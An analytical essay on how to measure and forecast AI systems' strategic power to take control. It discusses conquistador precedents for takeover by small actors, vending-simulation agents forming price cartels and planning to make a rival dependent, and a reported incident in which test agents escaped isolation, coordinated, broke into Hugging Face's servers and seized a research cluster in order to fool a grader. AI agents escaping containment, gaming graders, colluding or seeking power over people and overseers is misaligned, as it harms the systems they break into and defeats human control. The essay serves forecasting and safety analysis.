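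The other players in most of these tests were also language models or simple programs, and what works on them may not work on people. Duffy and colleagues staged a position in Diplomacy in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than reasons or appeals to fairness. The largest shifts in attitude came from a fake administrator's command to obey, hidden in a message. All the other players were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small. A legislator would probably not change sides after receiving such a message, so Turkey's success with it is weak evidence of a system's ability to persuade people.

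Time is another difference. Shadarevian and colleagues rejected any game that lasted more than ten moves per player on average when the players moved at random. A model that plans well across ten moves may or may not be able to follow a plan for a year while its allies change jobs, its information goes out of date and its original goal stops making sense. Diplomacy lasts longer and includes shifting alliances, but its players can always see the score.

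Games are still useful despite these differences. Researchers can give each system the same resources and position in a game, so that differences in results come mostly from skill. This is nearly impossible to arrange with real companies or governments. Games can also reveal weaknesses that general tests miss, such as failing to act on a correct prediction. And because researchers can generate new games, a model can't succeed by remembering old solutions.

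However, harder games will be necessary. Researchers could compare the models with perfect play in 27 of the 50 card games. The five leading models broke even against a perfect player, and GPT-6 Astra chose a best move in 99.1 per cent of the decisions the researchers could score. Once several systems play a game almost perfectly, their results no longer show which is the better strategist, even if the systems differ greatly in other settings.

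For now, forecasters have reason to treat skill at short contests as fairly general among language models. If one model clearly beats another in several unfamiliar games, it will probably beat it in the next one. Forecasters should score coordination with partners separately, and they shouldn't infer from either score how well a system would run a company or win over a parliament. To justify that inference, researchers would need to test the same dozen or so systems on both games and long projects involving people, and find that game scores predicted project success better than general ability did.

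## How far skill can make up for a lack of resources

Outside games, an AI agent trying to gain influence would probably start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing it. Gooen's example of a dangerous strategist, by contrast, already had $10 billion. If strategic skill can make up for an agent having far fewer resources than its opponents, it deserves much more attention from forecasters.

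One success is rarely enough to close a large gap in resources. An actor with a thousandth of its rival's resources has to double its own about ten times to catch up (2¹⁰ = 1,024), even if the rival's resources don't grow. This is only possible if the actor can use each gain to get the next one, which depends partly on how fungible power is.

### Three conquests

Kokotajlo thinks history shows that small groups can use skill to make up for a lack of resources. *Cortes, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three European commanders who conquered large regions in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had brought down the Aztec Empire by 1521. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but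 by 1513 he had taken several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo was replying to an argument he had heard from Christiano and Katja Grace that an actor can't take over the world unless it has more power than everyone else combined. On this view, it must start very powerful or grow much faster than the rest of the world. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called the model behind such arguments simplistic. Cortés had about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital alone, and Spain sent him few reinforcements.

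Cortés defeated the Aztecs by recruiting local allies, who eventually made up about 98 per cent of his army. He then sent similar armies against neighbouring states. Pizarro also had local allies, and for a time he could control the Incas through their captive emperor, Atahualpa, because they thought cooperating would keep him safe.

Kokotajlo credits these victories to both better technology and better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better than he did. He thinks the Europeans' advantage in strategy came mostly from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had been seizing ports around Africa for decades, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

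### How much of it was skill?

Readers of Kokotajlo's post thought he had underrated technology. Small groups of Spanish cavalry routed thousands of Inca soldiers who had never fought horses, and the Incas won more open battles after they gained experience against cavalry. Afonso's opponents had weapons much like his, but Portuguese ships may have given him a large advantage. But a technological gap doesn't always lead to conquest. Japan was far behind the Western powers in the 1850s and still kept its independence.

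Disease is a more serious objection. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital before Cortés took it, and an epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor and set off a civil war shortly before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that this doesn't change the conclusion much. If a small force conquers a region that was 10,000 times as strong before disease took away 90 per cent of its strength, the force has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times as strong.

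His critics answered that when a society loses nine people in ten, it also loses its chain of command. If that leaves it with only a thousandth of its former strength, the invaders faced an opponent just ten times as strong as they were, and horses and steel might be enough to explain the result. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this concession after reading three history books. He also points out that disease didn't help Afonso.

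The examples might also mislead because they are all successes. Kokotajlo says he found Afonso only after predicting, from the other two cases, that there would be similar stories from the same period. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there weren't many comparable attempts that failed. His correct prediction is some evidence against luck, but he was looking for another success. Smaller expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Kokotajlo admits to a vague worry that the conquistadors were just lucky.

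The written record may also favor the Spaniards, since much of it comes from their own letters and memoirs. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that these sources present the conquest as a just war and treat the local people as childlike. A writer who saw his enemies this way might well exaggerate how easily the Spaniards outwitted them.

Robert Clive's victory in Bengal in 1757 depended less on new weapons or disease than on a secret deal. Clive, who worked for the British East India Company, made the deal with Mir Jafar, the commander of the Bengali ruler's army, and a large part of that army deserted its ruler at the Battle of Plassey. The company immediately received £2.5 million and later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for more soldiers. But Clive started with the support of a rich company and professional troops.

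These cases are good evidence that an actor with few soldiers can win by gaining the use of other people's soldiers. It is less certain how much of that success was due to skill. Position helped too, since Cortés and Pizarro probably got audiences with local rulers partly because they claimed to represent a powerful king.

### Businesses that start with $500

Researchers can more easily study how AI agents do in business, because they can give an agent a small sum and see how much it has later. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and set prices, while coping with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

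Scores in simulated vending have risen quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 on average and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 by August.

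That is more than 22 times the starting money. An agent that could multiply its money by 22 every year would pass the $10 billion of Gooen's example in its sixth year. But a vending machine has a limited number of customers, so once the agent can afford all the stock it can sell, more money won't increase its earnings. The best agent also earns far less than the machine could make. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, although this figure is calculated and people have not achieved it in the simulation.

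Competition makes it harder to grow. In another version of the simulation, several agents run machines in the same place and can e-mail one another. The Japanese site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it itself.

Agents with competitors can also try to turn money into power over others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. The agent wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This was only a plan inside a simulation, but it would have used one gain to get another, much as Cortés did.

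Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was less deceptive and joined fewer price cartels than earlier models, but also did worse in the business simulation. Some of the earlier models' success may therefore have come from tactics that would eventually get a real business into trouble.

### Real shops

Agents have made less money in real shops. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. After the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a business because the agent made too many mistakes. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better software for tracking customers, among other changes. Claudius opened vending machines in New York and London, and weeks when it lost money became rare.

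Another trial, with the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, failed financially. Futurism reports that the agent had $1,000 to spend and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for seven vending machines in company offices, or about $2,000 per machine before costs.

In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. An early report, *When an AI agent opens a new store*, put the shop's revenue at only $2,000. A co-founder of Andon Labs said that Luna could do each task separately but might lack "a strategic element" needed to make a profit.

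Luna's power also depends on Andon Labs. The agent hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Even if Luna became very good at running shops, Andon Labs would still own the business and could replace Luna with another agent.

### Persuading strangers

Allies mattered more than money in the conquests, so persuasion experiments are in some ways a closer test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade.

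In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

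| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, though the improvement could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

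The AI's lead over coached debaters seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than they were (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, even when many of those claims were false.

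The advantage of speed looks more like a resource than like Moses's skill at predicting what legislators would overlook, because an AI system's speed comes from computing power, and whoever pays for more of it can hold more conversations at once. Speed might also matter less in a meeting with a minister, where nobody can say 300 words in a second.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company asked participants to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence.

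In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from all four experiments about the same issues again. For most people in the first three, about ten months had passed. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

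Someone who wants lasting allies would therefore probably have to keep talking to them, and it isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. But a fading effect is enough if it lasts until people make a decision that is hard to reverse. Moses needed legislators to vote for each bill only once, and the powers those bills granted lasted for decades.

Persuasive skill is also limited by access to an audience, which was not an obstacle here because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, which favours actors who already have money or an audience. They also suggest that the companies building the most persuasive systems could gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for.

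### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents gained unintended access during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, but it meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. Some of them found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

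Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

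The message board used in the attack began when one agent asked for help with a task it couldn't solve. Another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget, later took over the first agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents persuaded others that had little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances but would give the group useful information. The agents also developed rules for claiming work and telling others to wait, though some ignored these rules and got in one another's way. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

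The agents' main motive seems to have been to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that a grader would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, gave a similar account. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

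Each agent started with few resources, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, some with enough computing power to run for days, and the message board let them pool their small shares into a large total. Cortés gathered allies in a similar way. But the agents' allies were mostly copies of the same model facing the same kind of problem, so they were presumably easier to persuade than the Aztecs' vassals.

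OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents used each piece of access to get more. They eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

The attack lasted only about two days. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. After their credentials failed, a few of them waited. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, then announced it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Meanwhile, other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Because of a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests, and it later quarantined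 the model that had driven the attack.

### Access without lasting influence

The agents could run commands on a company's servers but had no say in what the company did. They gained no money or legal authority, and no person took their side. The incident therefore meets only half of the test proposed earlier for the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. The agents gained access that their owners hadn't meant to give them, but lost it when people tried to take it back.

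Such agents might have been able to keep their access, but they had little reason to try because they wanted to pass a test that would soon be over. Agents with a long-term goal might have worked more quietly or prepared for being locked out.

The message boards lasted longer than the attack. Agents started the first one in May, and OpenAI staff noticed signs of it that month and again in June. In late June, responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, but agents had a new one running within days. They kept this form of power for about two months, with one interruption, mainly because the people who could have ended it didn't realise how much it mattered.

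The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. Even so, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely had strategic effects

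Human hackers have also found it hard to turn access into influence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that people have long called cyber weapons strategic, but attackers have almost always used them tactically. Disabling a radar station during an air raid would be a tactical use. A strategic effect would be broad and lasting, such as making a government abandon a war.

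Sulmeyer argues that cyber operations have had limited strategic use because attackers have struggled to predict their effects, work within complicated secrecy rules, and gather enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most, and that AI agents will ease it more than the other two problems. He therefore expects AI to make cyber operations much more useful for strategic ends.

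The Hugging Face incident supports him on the supply of expertise, since hundreds of agents worked on the attack at once and many specialised in different parts of it. But the agents also spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, which shows how much an attacker still depends on predicting correctly what it needs to do, however many experts it has.

Even a successful attack might not give the attacker what it wants. An AI agent that could shut down a country's electricity would be in much the same position as Riker's man with a grenade. To get a law changed or a rival dismissed, it would have to make a credible threat, negotiate, and convince the government it would keep its side of the deal. Those steps depend on the social and political skills that Weinstein-Raun includes in strategic ability. The agents at Hugging Face never had to use those skills on people.

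### Which gains led to more power

The cases differ in what the actors did with their first gains.

| Use of the first gain | Cases |
|---|---|
| Turned into further power that lasted for years | Cortés used his allies to conquer new territory, and Clive's deal with Mir Jafar brought the East India Company money and later taxes |
| Turned into further power, then lost within days | Agents used their first access to Hugging Face to get deeper into its systems |
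| Planned but not shown to have worked | Fable 5 wanted to use its business to control a rival's prices |
| Not turned into further power | Agents made profits with vending machines, and AI systems changed opinions and raised donations |

The AI cases in the last row show that AI agents can make a first gain from a small start, but they are poor evidence about whether an agent could build on that gain, because the agents had little chance to try. The simulated year ended, the donations went to a charity, and nobody gave the AI systems in the persuasion experiments a goal beyond a single conversation.

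Cortés and Clive could also keep what they won, because they could command soldiers, sign treaties and own property, and other people recognised their right to do so. In the AI cases, the shops belonged to Andon Labs and the computers to OpenAI. An AI agent could try to make up for not having these rights by working through people who can own things and hold office. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people in which the group with AI advisers wins. The advisers gradually become the real rulers because the people who obey them can put down anyone who rebels.

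The advisers would still have to keep their patrons from turning on them or on one another. Pizarro failed to do this, and followers of his former partner killed him in 1541. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico from Cortés within a few years of his victory, much as Rockefeller later took the bridge authority from Moses.

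## Whether people equipped with AI can keep pace with AI agents

People who compete with an AI agent will often have AI systems too, perhaps even copies of the same model, whereas Cortés's opponents had no horses or steel weapons of their own. An agent that could beat an unaided government or company might therefore still lose to a government or company that uses AI well, so forecasters have to decide whom to compare the agent with.

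### A standard that moves

A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pressed Weinstein-Raun on whether the "best groups of humans" in his milestone can use AI. If they can, the standard rises as AI improves, and agents might never meet it however powerful they become. If they can't, an agent could meet the standard and still be weaker than people with good AI systems, so it would be odd to say that humanity had lost at that point.

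Weinstein-Raun replied that a moving standard seemed fine, because people's strategic capacity changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for example, let them coordinate in ways they couldn't before. The commenter pointed out that people might then escape the danger by always staying ahead of AI agents. Weinstein-Raun thought this was possible in principle, but it wasn't his main hope, because AI agents could adopt many of the same improvements. The exceptions he gave were brain–computer interfaces and "superbabies" (children genetically selected or edited for high ability).

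Comparing AI agents with groups that use AI, rather than with unaided groups, can change a forecast by years. Suppose strategic power could be measured on a single scale, on which unaided groups stay at 100. Groups with AI start at 120 and improve by 30 per cent a year, while the best agent starts at 80 and improves by 50 per cent a year. The agent passes the unaided groups after about seven months but takes almost three years to pass the groups with AI. It would never pass them if they also improved by 50 per cent a year.

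### A human chief executive with AI engineers

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that people equipped with AI could keep up with AI agents. They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI.

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. People can judge the result of a short-term goal, such as software or a bridge design, on its own merits, but they can't confidently judge a plan to raise a company's value over ten years until someone has tried it. For AI to take control, they say, powerful systems with long-term goals would have to be so much better in several key domains that a country or company using only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

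They doubt this mainly because the world is hard to predict far ahead. As in Heninger's pinball example, extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one forecasts, so an AI engineer should be more useful than an AI chief executive. Long plans are also hard to learn. If an agent gets a reward only at the end, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, it will complete a 50-step plan about once in 200 attempts.

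People can also use ideas they couldn't have come up with. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and an executive could check the reasoning. The executive would have to trust the AI blindly only if the plan resembled a queen sacrifice in chess, which may not make sense until someone works through a vast number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such plans pay off in the real world.

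Barak and Edelman's most concrete evidence comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent.

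This evidence is weak. In the same figures, executives' scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. Differences between people also can't show how much a system far outside the human range would gain. A reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs to find only one case in which a very deep strategy works. That's a fair reply to the essay's confident title, though the system would also have to recognise the case in advance.

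### How the argument has aged

Barak and Edelman's claims about training are now the most outdated. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. Developers now use it widely to train language models to act as agents, and some of those agents can keep a simulated business running for a year.

Barak and Edelman also expected that a system trained on separate tasks would not sacrifice one task to do better at later ones. Yet some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face sacrificed their own chances of success to get information for the group. This falls far short of a plan to take over the world, but it shows that training on separate tasks doesn't guarantee that agents will work separately.

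The claim about strategy has held up better. AI systems don't forecast much better than professionals, and when running simulated vending machine businesses, they still earn much less than a strong strategy could earn.

However, the argument is about the quality of decisions and largely leaves out their number. An AI chief executive no wiser than a human one could still negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once. The human executive could delegate those negotiations to AI systems, but would then have to either check the agreements or let the systems set much of the firm's strategy.

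### Do people and AI make good teams?

Barak and Edelman assume that people and AI tools will perform well together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

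The result depended on which was better. When people were, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
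| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, people will help AI least on the tasks where it is furthest ahead of them, which are the tasks where they would most need to keep up.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, so the figures may not apply to today's models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore had AI agents find and analyse newer experiments that all used generative AI. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen team would beat a randomly chosen person about 65 per cent of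 the time, and the better of person and AI about 40 per cent of the time.

The second figure is less certain because it comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also included a test of the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, the pattern has persisted through a change from classifiers to language models.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that the best autonomous agent would have come second among the top ten human teams in a hacking contest, for $96 in computing costs. Some problems that were hard for the agents were manageable for people, and vice versa. The study therefore recommends dividing the work so that agents do most of it while people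 occasionally steer and check them.

Organising a team also takes skill. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions with AI agents and simulated people. Adding members could make a team perform worse unless it had some structure, such as a shared memory and a designated person to approve certain actions. Real people might behave differently.

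People may also improve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the papers behind the 2024 analysis and tentatively linked better human–AI teamwork to telling people how their decisions had turned out. A leader whose plans take years gets little feedback of this kind.

People with AI would still not necessarily lose to an AI agent, because a company whose AI does better without human help can let it work alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing by themselves. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, and Barak and Edelman presume this is because the human partners would add nothing. Even then, a chess player could do as well as the program by playing its moves.

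Keeping pace becomes difficult when people can't trust the AI with the decision. In the 2024 analysis, people had the final say in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and when the AI was better than the people at the task, the team usually did worse than the AI alone. Governments and companies that doubted their AI's goals would have good reason to accept this worse performance, but a misaligned agent competing with them would not have to.

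This also makes AI agents harder to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that researchers should test people and AI together, and notes that some figures already measure this combination without being labelled that way. For example, when Anthropic reports the longest tasks that Claude completes in real conversations, the user has chosen the task, corrected mistakes and perhaps solved part of the problem. Such a figure is better evidence of how well equipped people are than of what an agent could do against them.

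### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano gives a more general reason to think people could keep pace, which applies even if AI is far better at strategy than any person. Suppose misaligned AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. If people divided their resources into 99 equal parts and managed each part as well as the AI systems managed theirs, each part should end up with as much influence as the AI systems. People would then keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

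The view that people equipped with AI can keep pace with AI agents relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them about as much. They could use aligned AI systems to find and carry out that strategy.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

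Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail. The main ones include:

- *Alignment*: people may be unable to build aligned systems that are as capable as the misaligned ones.
- *Human fragility*: people need food, air and protection from disease, while an AI system that doesn't care about them can ignore these needs, or attack them.
- *Persuasion*: an AI system might manipulate people into wanting something else, and their own systems might not be able to protect them.
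- *Coordination*: AI systems with simple, explicit goals might find it easier to agree on a compromise than people do.
- *Short-term wants*: people spend resources on living well now, while an AI system might invest everything.

Christiano thinks the last of these would give AI systems only a one-time advantage. Suppose people who own half of humanity's 99 per cent spend it all, and the rest invest as successfully as the AI systems do. The investors start with 49.5 times as much as the AI systems, so they end up with about 98 per cent of the long-run influence, and the AI systems' share only doubles, to about 2 per cent. The outcome is much worse if nearly everyone spends. If the AI systems' resources grow by 20 per cent a year and everyone else's by 10 per cent, the AI systems catch up in about 53 years.

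Alignment is the most serious item on the list, because people need aligned systems to copy the strategies at all. A system that followed its users' instructions too closely would also repeat their mistakes, such as starting a car company because they had heard that cars were profitable. Christiano answers that people could ask for something broader, such as flexible influence that they can later use as they wish. The system could then choose a strategy its users would never have thought of. But they would have to trust that the influence was really theirs, and they might be unable to check. He also worries that some people will hand their resources to misaligned systems because it seems like a good idea at the time.

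Even if people copied AI agents' strategies perfectly, they would only preserve their share of the total. If an AI agent threatened to release a deadly virus, being able to make the same threat wouldn't make people any safer. The copying argument works best when the two sides are dividing something that neither can destroy.

### When one agent's power depends on another's

The formal measures of power also change when other agents can respond. Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended POWER to games with several players:

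POWER of a player = average over its possible goals of the best result it could expect, given how the others play

Suppose an AI agent tries to break into one of two servers, A or B, and a security team can watch only one at a time. The team gets 1 point if it is watching the server the agent attacks; otherwise, the agent gets 1 point. Each side has only one goal, so no averaging over goals is needed.

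| Team watches A | Agent attacks A | Attacks stopped | Team's POWER | Agent's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 80% of the time | 74% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In the first row, the team could stop 80 per cent of attacks by always watching A, so its POWER is 0.8. The agent could succeed 90 per cent of the time by always attacking B, so its POWER is 0.9. These add up to more than the 1 point available because each side could exploit the other's habits, though they couldn't both do so at once.

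If the agent starts choosing at random, as in the second row, it succeeds almost twice as often. Its own POWER stays at 0.9, because that depends on the team's habits, but the team's POWER falls to 0.5. When the team also chooses at random, their combined POWER falls to 1. Stavrianos proves that in games with a fixed total to share, the players' combined POWER is never less than that total, and equals it only when no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. He suggests that as agents get smarter and miss fewer opportunities, power will become scarcer.

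The last row shows that this needn't happen at every step. The agent has noticed the team's habit and always attacks B, so it succeeds nine times in ten. Yet the team's POWER is now 1, because the team could stop every attack by watching B. A high POWER value might therefore mean only that people have an excellent opportunity they haven't noticed.

One side can also gain power without the other losing any. Suppose two engineers each get 1 point if they meet at the same server, A or B. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of 0.5. If they agree to always meet at A, each has a POWER of 1.

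AI assistants can take power from some people as they give it to others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then estimated how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence than when the assistant acted at random.

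The assistant had no goal of harming anyone, but in one layout it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. The rate was highest for assistants that worked out what the user wanted and could freeze the bystander for three turns. It fell to 27 per cent when assistants with the same abilities instead tried to increase the user's empowerment. Unlike real people, the simulated bystanders couldn't complain or change their behaviour in response.

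Describing this as a contest between "people with AI" and AI agents is therefore partly a simplification. The best-equipped companies and governments might keep pace while people without good AI systems lost power to them. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In about half the layouts where the earlier assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment, but the user reached fewer goals. A company competing with an AI agent might be reluctant to accept that tradeoff.

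## How a measure of strategic power would enter a forecast

Forecasters could use a measure of strategic power to predict when AI systems will be able to take control of events away from people. They would need to compare the systems' power with that of the people who would oppose them. They could also use the measure to predict whether the systems will try, but they would then need to know something about the systems' goals as well.

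### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070. He breaks the argument into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build systems with his three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
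| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published this estimate of about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. When he entered low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

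The fifth premise depends most directly on strategic power. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a system could do that much damage and still be far from controlling humanity. How much further it could go would depend on its skill, resources and position. For example, it could control automated factories more easily than ones that need human workers, and its hacking would have to beat the defences in place at the time. If a good measure of strategic power led Carlsmith to raise this premise from 40 to 80 per cent, his estimate would double to about 10 per cent.

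The first premise depends partly on strategic skill, because his three properties include high ability at tasks that give power. The fourth depends on both power and motives, since a system has to seek power and get enough of it to do serious damage. A measure of strategic power would help little in assessing the third premise, which is mostly about how hard it is to control AI systems' motives.

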